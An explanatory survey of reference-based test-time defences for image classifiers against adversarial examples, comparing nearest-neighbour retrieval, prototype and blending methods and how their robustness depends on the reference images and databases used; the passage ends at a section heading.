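# Test-time defences that correct adversarial images with clean reference examples, and how far they depend on the references chosen

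## What is a reference-based defence, and what is it meant to stop?

A reference-based defence protects an image classifier against adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered slightly to make the classifier get them wrong. The defence compares each incoming image with clean examples, or with summaries of them, and uses the comparison to correct the information the classifier uses. The references might be photographs from a large database, one random picture of each class, or an average that the defender computed beforehand. The comparison and correction happen at prediction time, whereas the more established approach is to train the network in advance to resist adversarial examples.

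### Adversarial examples and how to measure them

Take an image $x$ with correct label $y$, a classifier $f$, and a loss $L$, a number that grows as the classifier's output departs from the right answer. The attacker wants the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(f(x+\delta),\, y)$$

while keeping every pixel within its valid range. The number $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change open to the attacker, and $p$ indicates the norm that measures it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three usual norms: $L_0$ counts the altered pixels, $L_2$ is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value.

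A budget is hard to interpret without knowing its norm. Attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, commonly have an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, which lets the attacker shift every colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255, or about 3%. Shifting all 3,072 values of an image by the full 8 steps makes a change with an $L_2$ length of about 1.7, more than three times the $L_2$ budget of 0.5 that Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) used on the same dataset in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*.

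Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it gets right whatever the attacker does within the budget. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) describe a standard CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0% at a budget of 8/255. One of the most robust networks they examined has a robust accuracy of 71.07%. Nobody can try every perturbation, so researchers run some strong attacks and measure the share of images that the classifier still gets right. This share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack can only lower it.

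Three attacks turn up again and again in this literature. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) studied in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, moves the image in small steps that raise the loss and brings it back inside the budget after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(f(x^t), y))\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the operation that brings the image back. The Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) turns the problem round and looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label, by minimising $\|\delta\|_p + c\cdot g(x+\delta)$, where $c$ is a weight and $g$ falls to zero or below exactly when the classifier gives that label.

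Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It combines two self-tuning versions of PGD with two other attacks, one of which needs no access to the model's gradients. They ran it on more than 50 published models, and in all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had claimed. They proposed it as a minimum test, but it is a weaker test for the defences discussed here. Croce, Gowal and colleagues point out that AutoAttack was designed for fixed models and may not work properly on systems that optimise something at prediction time.

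### What the attacker knows

How strong a defence looks depends on how much the attacker knows about it. The US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes three levels of knowledge. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, its architecture and any defence in place. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most submit images and read the answers. A grey-box attacker is anywhere in between, such as one who knows the architecture but has no copy of the weights. Black-box attackers can also use a transfer attack, in which they train a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge, and try the resulting images on the real target.

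An attacker may also know the references, but the three labels do not specify whether this knowledge is included. Croce, Gowal and colleagues gave the attacker the parameters of the classifier and of every auxiliary model, but withheld the state of the random number generator. If a defence used outside images, they gave the attacker those images when they were fixed in the defence's code, and otherwise let the attacker guess at the distribution they came from. An attacker can therefore know the whole pool of references without knowing which ones the defence will pick for a given image. Two papers that both report white-box results may differ on whether the attacker knows which references will be picked, so readers need to check each study's definition.

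A defence-aware attack is designed to defeat the whole system, including the step that uses references. Someone who runs PGD on the classifier alone and then feeds the resulting images to the defended system is carrying out a transfer attack, however much they know about the classifier.

### Fixing the weights in advance, or correcting at prediction time

The main defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a contest between two optimisations:

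$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\Big]$$

The inner part is the attack from before. The outer part adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ so that the loss stays low even on the worst perturbation the attack can find. In practice, this means repeatedly generating adversarial versions of the training images and training the network on them with their correct labels. The weights don't change after training ends. NIST lists adversarial training among three classes of defence that have proved resilient, but notes that it takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on clean images.

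In *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2023) divide the life of a model into five stages. At the last stage, inference, the defender controls only the incoming samples and can try to reject or correct them. Correcting the image itself is called purification, which means altering it to try to remove an adversarial perturbation before classification. Croce, Gowal and colleagues use a slightly broader definition that also includes methods that leave the image unchanged and adjust the network's parameters or internal activations for each input. Reference-based defences include both kinds.

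Such a step is attractive because a defender can add it to an existing classifier, often without retraining, and because it can correct each image differently. But when Croce, Gowal and colleagues re-tested nine defences that optimise at prediction time, they found that none significantly improved on a good fixed model, and prediction took between 2 and 518 times as long. Only one of the nine used additional images, so the result is a reason for caution about the wider family but only weak evidence about the use of references.

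### The idea that perturbations leave the set of natural images

The usual reason for expecting a correction to work is geometric. A CIFAR-10 image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and almost every point in that space looks like television static. Photographs occupy a very thin part of it, known as the data manifold. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the natural images of one class vary along only about 10 to 20 dimensions. A network is trained on photographs, so its training constrains its output on the manifold and hardly anywhere else. A small step in an arbitrary direction will almost certainly leave the manifold, and off the manifold the network's output could be anything.

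*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) describes the off-manifold assumption, which is that adversarial images lie off the manifold of clean images. It traces the assumption to Szegedy and colleagues, who gave one of the first accounts of adversarial examples in deep networks. If the assumption holds, the natural remedy is to move the image back towards the manifold, and clean references are useful because they are known to lie on it.

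*When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) offers some support for this, citing an earlier experiment that used a generative model to approximate the manifold and found that most adversarial examples had left it. But perturbations that stay on the manifold can fool networks too. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* constructed two kinds of approximately on-manifold examples and found that they succeeded more often than off-manifold ones. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues used artificial data that lie on spheres, so the manifold is known exactly. Their attack runs PGD but rescales the point to its original length after every step. This keeps the point on its sphere, so any misclassified point the attack finds is still a legitimate example of its class.

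The question remains open in large part because nobody knows the true manifold of photographs. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) splits perturbations into a part along the manifold and a part pointing away from it, but it approximates the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and rebuilds them, so the split is only as accurate as that approximation. *When adversarial examples are excusable* uses a family of synthetic datasets instead, on the grounds that the question is so hard to decide for natural images.

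Salvatore and colleagues reviewed the competing explanations for adversarial examples in 2026 and found no consensus. They argue that the off-manifold account is incomplete because on-manifold examples also exist. They attribute adversarial examples to the network's categories. By their account, the set of inputs that a standard CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to one class has around 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, so every image lies close to every class. This would also produce off-manifold examples, so the two accounts overlap.

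For a defender, the natural-image idea is thus a working hypothesis that probably describes many attacks. Where it fails, the attacked image is already among natural images, and moving it closer to them in general may not bring it closer to the right class. *When adversarial examples are excusable* also observes that defences built on the hypothesis have done badly so far. That counts against those defences more than against the hypothesis, since attackers can get around a defence even if the idea behind it is sound.

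### Three steps that most of these defences share

Reference-based defences differ a good deal in their details, but most of them fit a common template.

1. Obtain references. The pool of clean examples or summaries available to the defence is its reference set. Where the defence samples or retrieves from the pool, the particular items it uses for one prediction are the reference draw.
2. Compare the input with them. The comparison usually takes place among features, the vectors of numbers by which a network represents images at some layer (also called embeddings). Two images with similar content should have features that lie close together, even if their pixels have little in common.
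3. Replace or correct the input's features. In the simplest case the defence takes a weighted average, $z' = (1-\lambda)\,z + \lambda\, r$, where $z$ stands for the input's features, $r$ for a combination of the references' features, and $\lambda$ for the pull strength.

A pull strength of 0 leaves the attacked features unchanged. At 1 the defence discards them, and the attacker can influence the prediction only through which references the defence selects or how it combines them. The attacker still has some influence if the defence retrieves references by similarity, because it uses the attacked image to find them. Not every method computes this exact average (some blend pixels, for example), but they all have to balance trust in the input against trust in the references.

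What serves as a reference varies more widely:

- images retrieved because they resemble the input, as in the web-scale retrieval defence of Dubey and colleagues;
- one random clean image from each class, as in RobustQuote;
- random clean images that the defence blends into the input;
- prototypes, which are single vectors that stand for a class and are usually the average of its examples' features, or other stored statistics of a dataset;
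- altered copies of the input itself, such as crops or flips.

Altered copies differ from the other kinds of reference because they are made from the attacked image itself. They need no database, but they may retain the perturbation, so it is doubtful whether they should be called clean.

Generative purification has the same goal but uses no reference set. Defense-GAN searches the images that a trained generator can produce for the one closest to the input, and classifies that image instead. DiffPure adds noise to the input, then cleans the result with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. Both defences use clean images only through what the model learned from them in training, and neither looks up individual images at prediction time.

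Croce, Gowal and colleagues included one purifier of this sort among the nine defences they re-tested. It adds random noise, takes ten denoising steps, repeats the process ten times and averages the predictions. Its developers had reported a robust accuracy of 69.71% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The attackers in the re-test did not know which noise the defence would draw, so they averaged their gradients over 200 random draws (expectation over transformation). This reduced the accuracy to 33.7%, still well above the 0% of the classifier alone.

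The same treatment might also defeat a random draw of reference images. A pool of real images also differs from a generator's weights because anyone who runs the defence, or an intruder, can inspect it, add to it or replace it. Does accuracy on clean or attacked images depend on which references are in the pool or the draw? And does the protection weaken once an attacker learns the references or guesses them well enough?

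## Why can clean references correct a prediction, and why can a poor choice spoil it?

A small model with invented numbers can show both effects. It doesn't describe any particular defence, but a reader can check it by hand, and its failures also occur in the published systems.

### How the references enter the prediction

The model uses the weighted average introduced earlier, $z'=(1-\lambda)\,z+\lambda\,m$, where $m=\sum_k w_k r_k$. Here $r_k$ is the features of reference $k$, and the weights $w_k$ are non-negative and add up to 1.

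A linear classifier then scores each class by a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and predicts the class with the highest score. Most image networks end in a linear layer that does this, so the model fits best when the correction happens just before that layer.

Take the true class and one rival. Let $a$ be the difference between their weight vectors and $b$ the difference between their constants. The margin of a feature vector $v$ is the true class's score minus the rival's, $M(v)=a\cdot v+b$, and the true class beats the rival when the margin is positive. Because $1-\lambda$ and $\lambda$ add up to 1, the constant passes through unchanged:

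$$M(z')=(1-\lambda)\,M(z)+\lambda\,M(m),\qquad M(m)=\sum_k w_k\,M(r_k)$$

The corrected margin is therefore the same weighted sum of $M(z)$ and $M(m)$. If the input shows a cat and the rival class is dog, cat photographs mostly have positive margins and dog photographs negative ones. An attack makes $M(z)$ negative, and the references correct the prediction if $M(m)$ is larger than $\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}|M(z)|$.

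Let the attacked input have a margin of −1 and let $\lambda$ be 0.5, so that the references need a combined margin above 1. Suppose the references drawn for this image have margins that average 1.5, with a standard deviation of 1. The corrected margin then averages 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.25, so the correction works on average but may still fail in any one draw. With a single reference, the corrected margin has a standard deviation of 0.5, so zero is half a standard deviation below the mean. If the margins are normally distributed, the correction fails in about 31% of draws. Averaging sixteen independent references with equal weights cuts the standard deviation to 0.125 and the failure rate to about 2%.

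If the references instead come from a poorly matched source and their mean margin is 0.8, the corrected margin averages −0.1. The correction then fails in about 58% of draws with one reference and about 79% with sixteen. Using more references does worse because averaging reduces chance variation but not the systematic mismatch, so the results fall closer to a mean that is below zero.

Work on few-shot learning, where a system must recognise new classes from a handful of labelled examples, supports the first half of this. In *A Theoretical Analysis of the Number of Shots in Few-Shot Learning*, Cao, Law and Fidler (2019) studied prototypes made by averaging $k$ examples, assuming normally distributed features with the same spread in every class. Their lower bound on accuracy multiplies the within-class noise by $1+1/k$, where the 1 comes from variation in the input and the $1/k$ from variation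 in the prototype. Increasing the number of examples from one to sixteen reduces this factor from 2 to about 1.06, and more examples cannot bring it below 1.

The 2% figure also relies on the sixteen references being independent. If their margins have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, the failure rate rises to about 20%. Retrieved neighbours are likely to be correlated because the defence selects them for being alike.

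### Pull strength and its price on clean images

A stronger pull toward the references can make up for weak ones. In the mismatched case, increasing $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the mean corrected margin from −0.1 to 0.08, and correction with sixteen references then fails in about 30% of draws.

The defence does not detect which inputs are attacked, so it also pulls clean ones towards the references. Suppose half the reference weight falls on images of the true class, with margin 2, and half on images of the rival, with margin −2. Their combined margin is 0, so at $\lambda=0.5$ a clean input's margin falls from 1 to 0.5. The prediction is still right, but it is easier to overturn.

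More generally, if a share $p$ of the weight falls on the true class, the references' combined margin is $4p-2$. At the same pull strength, the clean input stays correct if $p$ is above one quarter, while the attacked input, with margin −1, is corrected only if $p$ is above three quarters. An even split therefore weakens the clean prediction without correcting the attacked one.

*Mixup Inference* (Pang, Xu and Zhu, 2019) derives a similar drawback for a defence that blends the input's pixels with random clean images and averages the predictions over many blends. In its idealised linear case, the classifier has a confidence of 1 in the right class for a clean input. If all the references come from other classes, blending lowers this to $1-\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the pull strength. (The paper instead uses $\lambda$ for the weight on the input, which is one minus the pull strength.)

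The right class can still have the highest confidence, because random references divide the rest among many wrong classes. With ten classes, each of the nine wrong ones gets $\lambda/9$ on average, so the clean prediction stays correct up to a pull strength of $\lambda = 0.9$. If every reference came from the same wrong class, the limit would be 0.5. The damage to clean accuracy therefore depends on how the wrong references are spread across classes as well as on how many there are.

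### Replacing the input altogether

At $\lambda=1$ the input's own margin drops out and $M(z')=M(m)$. For the attacked input with a margin of −1, the model gives these failure rates:

| Pull strength | Mean reference margin | Mean corrected margin | Failures with one reference | Failures with sixteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 31% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 58% | 79% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 45% | 30% |
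| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 7% | below 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 21% | 0.07% |

Full replacement seems to work easily here, even with mismatched references, because the mean reference margin is assumed to be positive. For that to hold, the defence must mostly pick references that resemble the true class, which requires information about the input. If it used the same references and weights every time, it would give every image the same prediction.

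Zhao and Cho (2018), in *Retrieval-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Improved Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, built a classifier of this type. It retrieves the clean images whose features are nearest to the input's, and computes a similarity score $\beta_k$ between the input and each of them:

$$\beta_k=r_k^{\top}U z,\qquad w_k=\frac{e^{\beta_k}}{\sum_j e^{\beta_j}},\qquad z'=\sum_k w_k r_k$$

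where $U$ is a matrix that the network learns in training. The final classifier receives only $z'$. Yet $z$, which may be under attack, appears in every score.

Suppose one reference comes from the true class and has margin 2, and another comes from the rival class and has margin −2. If the true-class reference's similarity score is higher by 2, it gets 88% of the weight and the corrected margin is about 1.5. If an attacker reverses that gap, the corrected margin is about −1.5, and the prediction is wrong even though both references are clean. The corrected margin always has the same sign as the similarity gap, so the similarity comparison has in effect become the classifier.

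Zhao and Cho tested this weakness by giving the attacker the network that computes the retrieval features and the classifier originally trained on top of it. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they counted a prediction as correct if the true class was among the top five. A one-step gradient attack, with a root-mean-square change of 1% of the pixel range, cut the defended system's accuracy from 77.68% to 20.17% and the undefended network's from 88.98% to 15%. The defence therefore lowered accuracy on clean images by about 11 points and raised it under this attack by about 5.

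On CIFAR-10 the same kind of attack did less harm, lowering the accuracy of a version with ten retrieved images from 80.80% to 53%. One likely reason is that the ImageNet system used a single feature network for both retrieval and weighting, so one perturbation could corrupt both, while the CIFAR-10 system used separately trained networks. Zhao and Cho also found that most of the retrieved images still belonged to the same class as the input or a similar one.

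### Four sources of dependence

A defence can depend on its references in four ways, and they call for different remedies.

The first is chance in the draw, which the model represents by the standard deviation of the reference margins. Agarwal, Yurochkin and Sun (2021), in *On sensitivity of meta-learning to support data*, measured how large this effect can be in few-shot learning. They took tasks with five classes, set aside 400 candidate images per class, and searched for the best and worst choices by swapping one example at a time. None of the candidates had been tampered with. For a classifier that compares inputs with class prototypes, on small photographs taken from the CIFAR-100 dataset, they found:

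| Examples per class | Worst choice found | Average random choice | Best choice found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.06% | 63.80% | 84.88% |
| 5 | 18.28% | 80.06% | 90.41% |
| 10 | 27.32% | 82.95% | 91.44% |

Random guessing would get 20%. Most of the bad examples looked like ordinary, representative pictures, so a person checking them by eye would probably have accepted them. Poor features did not cause the failures either. In one task with another method, a linear classifier trained on all the candidates reached 94.3%, while the worst choice of five images gave 2.9% with the same features.

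Agarwal and colleagues explain this by the margins between classes. A margin that is wide enough with hundreds of examples can be too narrow when a single example represents each class. In their theorem for two normally distributed classes, the separation needed to guarantee protection against an unlucky choice of example grows in proportion to the number of feature dimensions, and one of their networks had 2,560 dimensions.

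These results are only an analogy for adversarial defences. The worst cases came from a deliberate search, and the paper notes that such examples are not prevalent. In few-shot learning the references also define the whole classifier, whereas a defence with a pull strength below 1 keeps part of the input. Training against the worst choices helped, but only on familiar classes. For one method, it raised worst-case accuracy from about 10% to 93% on the classes used in training, while accuracy on new classes stayed at about 5%. Most reference-based defences are in the more favourable situation, because they classify into the classes they were trained on.

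Chance matters more if an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly. A correction that fails in 31% of draws will fail at least once in five independent tries about 84% of the time. With sixteen references, that chance is about 11%. *RobustQuote* (Lemarchant, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that draws one random image per class, and reports this effect with AutoAttack, which attacks each image several times. Every attempt triggers a new draw, so the procedure ends up looking for the weakest set of references.

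References may be clean and correctly labelled but differ from the images to be classified in subject, style or quality. A source mismatched in this way lowers the mean reference margin for many inputs at once, and drawing more references from it doesn't help, as the worked example showed. *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search* (Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2019) reports that matching a database to the task improved results by 1 to 4 percentage points at equal size. Dubey and colleagues also found "spurious" neighbours that belonged to none of the classes under consideration. Because the classifier tends to be very unsure about such images, they gave less weight to neighbours with uncertain predictions.

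Missing classes are a more extreme problem. Suppose the reference set has no images from the input's class and all the weight falls on a rival with margin −2. At $\lambda=0.5$, a clean input with margin 1 ends up at −0.5, so it is misclassified even without an attack. Images of other classes may still be classified correctly, so overall accuracy can hide the problem. Lemarchant and colleagues avoid missing classes by requiring an image of every class in each draw. Their defence replaces the token that summarises the input for classification with a weighted mix of the corresponding tokens from the references, and they expect most of the weight to fall on the image of the correct class. They describe the prediction as "highly dependent on the choice of the reference images".

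The fourth source is wrong retrieval, where the pool contains suitable references but the search misses them or the weighting favours others. This can happen on a clean image when the features capture the wrong kind of similarity, such as a shared background. An attacker can also cause it. A mismatched source or a missing class will generally lower clean accuracy somewhere, but retrieval that works perfectly on clean images may still fail under attack.

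Dubey and colleagues found that features from earlier layers of the network lost less accuracy as the perturbation grew, probably because the perturbation had not yet affected them much. But these earlier features also match images by superficial similarities more often, and features from later layers gave better accuracy overall.

### What the linear model leaves out

Real networks are not linear between images, so a blend of two sets of features may get a score that neither of them suggests. Pang and colleagues make this explicit. They write the prediction for a blend of an attacked image $x_0+\delta$ and a clean reference $x_s$, in terms of pull strength, as

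$$F(\tilde x)=(1-\lambda)H(x_0)+\lambda H(x_s)+G\big((1-\lambda)\delta;\,\tilde x_0\big)$$

Here $H$ is the linear part, $G$ is the non-linear effect of the perturbation, and $\tilde x_0$ is what the blend would have been without the attack. The formula shows two reasons why the defence can work. Blending shrinks the perturbation to $1-\lambda$ times its original size, and the perturbation now acts on a different image from the one it was designed for. A defence that blends features after the network has processed the attacked image benefits less from the second effect, because the perturbation has already affected the layers before the blend.

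The correction depends heavily on how linear the network's predictions are between images. Mixup training makes them more nearly linear by teaching the network with blended images and labels blended in the same proportions. Pang and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 images with ten steps of PGD at an $L_\infty$ perturbation limit of 8/255, using an attacker unaware of the defence's blending. Blending the attacked images with images from other classes raised a mixup-trained network's accuracy from 3.6% to 26.1%. With the same blending, an ordinarily trained network reached only 7.4%.

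The model also includes only one rival class. When there are many classes, the true class has to score higher than every other class, and references that raise its margin over one may lower its margin over another.

Its most important simplification is that it fixes the input's margin at −1. An attacker who knows about the correction can keep lowering the margin after the undefended classifier has failed. At a pull strength of 0.5 and a mean reference margin of 1.5, the correction fails on average once the input's margin drops below −1.5. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses (2020)* points out that a perturbation against random blending is measured by its average success over many draws, so the attacker can aim at the average without predicting any particular reference. If the perturbation budget allows a margin of −2.5, correction with one reference fails in about 84% of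 draws, and correction with the average of sixteen fails almost every time. Averaging makes the result more predictable, which helps the attacker once the perturbation is strong enough to outweigh the references.

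## How does replacing an image with its nearest clean neighbours work, and how much does the database matter?

A defence can discard an attacked image's features by finding clean images that resemble it and classifying those instead, which amounts to a pull strength of 1. The early versions searched the network's own training images.

### Neighbours from the training set

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, based the prediction on the neighbours' labels. Their method, DkNN, starts with an ordinary trained network and stores the output of every layer for every training image. When a new image arrives, DkNN runs it through the network and finds, separately at each layer, the 75 training images with the most similar outputs. It then scores each candidate class $j$ by counting the neighbours that disagree with it:

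$$\alpha(x,j)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big|\{i\in\Omega_\ell(x): i\neq j\}\big|$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers and $\Omega_\ell(x)$ is the collection of 75 labels found at layer $\ell$. A low score means the training data support the class at every layer.

A raw count is hard to interpret, so DkNN compares it with the scores that a separate set of clean images get for their correct labels. The support for class $j$ is the share of those images scoring at least $\alpha(x,j)$. DkNN predicts the class with the most support and reports that support as the prediction's credibility. Suppose DkNN is applied to a three-layer network, and 200 of a handwritten digit's 225 neighbours have the label 3, so the score for 3 is 25. If 60 of 750 clean images score 25 or more, DkNN predicts a 3 with a credibility of only 8%.

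DkNN checks every layer because a perturbation starts small and grows as it passes through the network. The early layers may still place an attacked image near examples of its true class, even if the last layer places it near another class.

Papernot and McDaniel tested this on handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers from street photographs (SVHN) and traffic signs (GTSRB). Clean accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of the plain network's. They then attacked the plain network and gave the resulting images to DkNN:

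| Dataset | Carlini-Wagner: plain network | Carlini-Wagner: DkNN | Iterated gradient attack: plain network | Iterated gradient attack: DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.7% | 94.4% | 0.7% | 16.8% |
| SVHN | 4.7% | 80.5% | 4.7% | 17.9% |
| GTSRB | 3.0% | 74.5% | 6.5% | 13.6% |

The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, so its images are probably only just inside the wrong class, with many neighbours still from the right one. The iterated attack, which is closely related to PGD, keeps perturbing the image until it has used all its steps. It defeated DkNN on most images even though it did not account for the neighbour search. Most of DkNN's wrong predictions had low credibility, so on this evidence the method is better at flagging errors than at correcting them.

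Zhao and Cho instead used the neighbours' features, combining them in the similarity-weighted average described earlier. The set of all such averages is the neighbours' convex hull. With three neighbours the hull is a triangle, and with more it is a solid shape with the neighbours at its corners. It is meant to approximate the data manifold near the input. Finding the point of the hull closest to the input would require a slow optimisation for every image, so the network learns weights that give good classifications. The resulting average always lies inside the hull but may not be the closest point to the input.

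The final classifier is trained on only a few points of each hull and could behave erratically on the rest. Zhao and Cho therefore added local mixup, which applies mixup training to random blends of the retrieved neighbours' features.

Zhao and Cho also compared five neighbours with ten, using the one-step attack on the retrieval features described earlier. On CIFAR-10, using ten raised clean accuracy from 75.6% to 80.8% and accuracy under attack from 46.4% to 53%. The plain network scored 85.15% on clean images and 14.05% under attack. On house numbers, under a slightly larger perturbation, both gains were below one percentage point. Zhao and Cho suspect that pictures of house numbers vary less than those of general objects, which would mean that five neighbours already cover most of the variation.

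### Fifty neighbours from a billion web images

Dubey and colleagues used a far larger pool and an unmodified ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, trained on ImageNet. The defence describes an image by averaging the network's activations at a late layer over all positions in the image, then compressing the resulting 2,048 numbers to 256. The defender does the same in advance for every image in the database.

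When an image arrives, the defence computes its 256 numbers and retrieves the 50 database images at the smallest Euclidean distance. An approximate search does this in milliseconds, even among billions of images. ResNet-50 has already classified the whole database, so the defence only has to look up the stored class probabilities $s^{(k)}$ of the 50 neighbours and average them:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_{c}\sum_{k=1}^{50} w_k\,s^{(k)}_c$$

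The database needs no human labels, which makes a collection of this size practical. Instead of labels, the defence averages the network's predictions for the neighbours, so any mistakes the network makes on these clean images enter the average.

Dubey and colleagues compared three ways of setting the weights. The simplest gives every neighbour $1/50$. The other two give more weight to neighbours that the network classifies confidently. The entropy weight is

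$$w=\Big|\log C+\sum_{c=1}^{C}s_c\log s_c\Big|$$

where $C$ is the number of classes, 1,000 for ImageNet. It is zero when the network spreads its probability evenly over all classes and largest when the network is certain of one. The diversity weight compares the highest probability, $\hat s_1$, with each of the next 20:

$$w=\sum_{m=2}^{21}(\hat s_1-\hat s_m)^3$$

The diversity rule penalises uncertain predictions much more than the entropy rule does. In an invented example, one neighbour has a probability of 0.9 for its top class and another has 0.2, with the remainder spread evenly over the other 999 classes. The first gets about 7 times the weight of the second under the entropy rule and about 92 times under the diversity rule. A neighbour split evenly between two dog breeds gets about 90% of the maximum weight under the entropy rule but only about 12% under the diversity rule.

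The diversity weight worked best. With a database of a billion images chosen to match the ImageNet classes, accuracy was 46.2% with the diversity weight, 42.9% with the entropy weight and 41.5% with equal weights when the attacker used the defender's own classifier to make the adversarial images. When the ImageNet training set was the database, the three accuracies were within 0.1 points of each other, probably because every training image belongs to one of the 1,000 classes, so there are few irrelevant neighbours to discount.

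### Accuracy with different databases

The attack was PGD with ten steps. Dubey and colleagues measured the perturbation relative to the image:

$$\Delta(x,x^*)=\frac{\|x-x^*\|_2}{\|x\|_2}$$

The main results use a distance of 0.06. For an image whose root-mean-square pixel value is half the maximum, this corresponds to a typical pixel change of just under 8 steps on the 255-step scale.

In this study, the grey-box attacker generates adversarial images with the defender's ResNet-50, and the black-box attacker uses a smaller network, ResNet-18. Neither accounts for the neighbour search, so both are transfer attacks on the defended system.

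| Database | Selection | Search features | Clean | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | – | 76.1% | 3.8% | 4.6% |
| 1 billion social-media images | hashtags matching ImageNet classes | standard | 68.1% | 46.2% | 58.7% |
| 50 billion social-media images | random | heavily compressed | 67.6% | 42.7% | 49.1% |
| YFCC-100M, 100 million Flickr images | none for this task | standard | 61.3% | 30.9% | 39.5% |
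| ImageNet training set, 1.28 million images | the classifier's own training data | standard | 47.1% | 28.6% | 31.2% |

Using the best database lowers clean accuracy by 8 points and recovers more than half of the accuracy lost to the grey-box attack. Using the ImageNet training set lowers clean accuracy by 29 points, even though it matches the task more closely than any other source.

No two databases in the table differ only in size, so the table can't be read as a ranking by size. Dubey and colleagues selected images differently for the billion-image and 50-billion-image databases, and they used more compact search features for the larger one so that they could store 50 billion entries. YFCC-100M comes from a different website, and its images were not selected by hashtag. ImageNet differs from YFCC-100M in source and curation, and the classifier has already trained on its images.

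The sizes of the gaps also suggest that the gains have several causes. Going from ImageNet to YFCC-100M makes the database 78 times as large but adds only 2.3 points of grey-box accuracy. Going from YFCC-100M to the billion selected images makes it 10 times as large and adds 15.3 points. If size were the only cause and each doubling added a fixed amount, the first step would have helped more than the second.

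Dubey and colleagues did run controlled comparisons. When they varied only the number of hashtag-selected images, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the database size:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx a+b\log_2 N$$

Each doubling of $N$ thus added about the same number of points, for both weak and strong perturbations. Improving a defence this way therefore requires much larger databases. Repeating the gain from expanding the database from 100 million to a billion images requires expanding it again to ten billion.

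The 50-billion-image database does 9.6 points worse against the black-box attacker than the database of one billion images selected to match the task. At equal size, this selection adds only 1 to 4 points, and the larger size should have helped, so the lack of selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The compressed features are the most obvious possible explanation for the rest, but no experiment tested them separately.

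Accuracy also rose with the number of neighbours, then levelled off at about 50 neighbours, for databases of both 100 million and a billion images. This fits the earlier worked example, in which averaging reduced only chance variation.

The billion-image database was only slightly more accurate than a crop ensemble on clean images and against the same grey-box attack. The crop ensemble, which averages the network's predictions over several crops of the image and needs no reference images, reached 65.2% on clean images and 45.6% against the grey-box attack, 2.9 and 0.6 points below the database defence. The gap was wider against the black-box attack, where the database defence reached 58.7% and the crop ensemble 51.2%. Image quilting, which rebuilds the picture from small clean patches, reached 61.8% against the black-box attack but only 41.4% on clean images.

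Accuracy alone may understate how much the neighbours help in practice. When the defence failed, it often confused closely related classes, such as a golden retriever with a labrador. An attacker trying to pass off a forbidden image as a harmless one gains little from such an error. Dubey and colleagues therefore think tests like theirs overestimate the attacker's success, and suggest that giving the attacker a randomly chosen target class would be more realistic.

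### The features used for the search

A large database helps little if the perturbation makes the search retrieve the wrong images. Dubey and colleagues tried four layers of ResNet-50 with the billion selected images. Early layers are more resistant to perturbations, but later ones are more accurate. Given this trade-off, they used a late layer for their main results. Zhao and Cho describe the extreme case of searching on raw pixels. An imperceptible perturbation would hardly change which images this search retrieves, but images with similar pixels often show different things, so clean accuracy would probably suffer.

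Training the feature network to resist attack might ease this conflict. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) retrieved neighbours from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, for both clean and attacked queries. The attack moved each query's features as far as possible from their original position within an $L_\infty$ budget of 4/255. DreamSim, a standard measure of image similarity, found sensible neighbours for the clean queries but not for the attacked ones. A robustly trained version of CLIP, a network that learns from images and their captions, found sensible neighbours for both. This supports the idea, but the comparison uses only a few example queries and doesn't measure classification accuracy, so it doesn't show how much a defence would gain.

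All the accuracies given so far for the web-scale defence are for attacks that ignore the search. Dubey and colleagues report only limited robustness when the attacker has the database and targets the retrieval features.

### Point clouds and databases of known attacks

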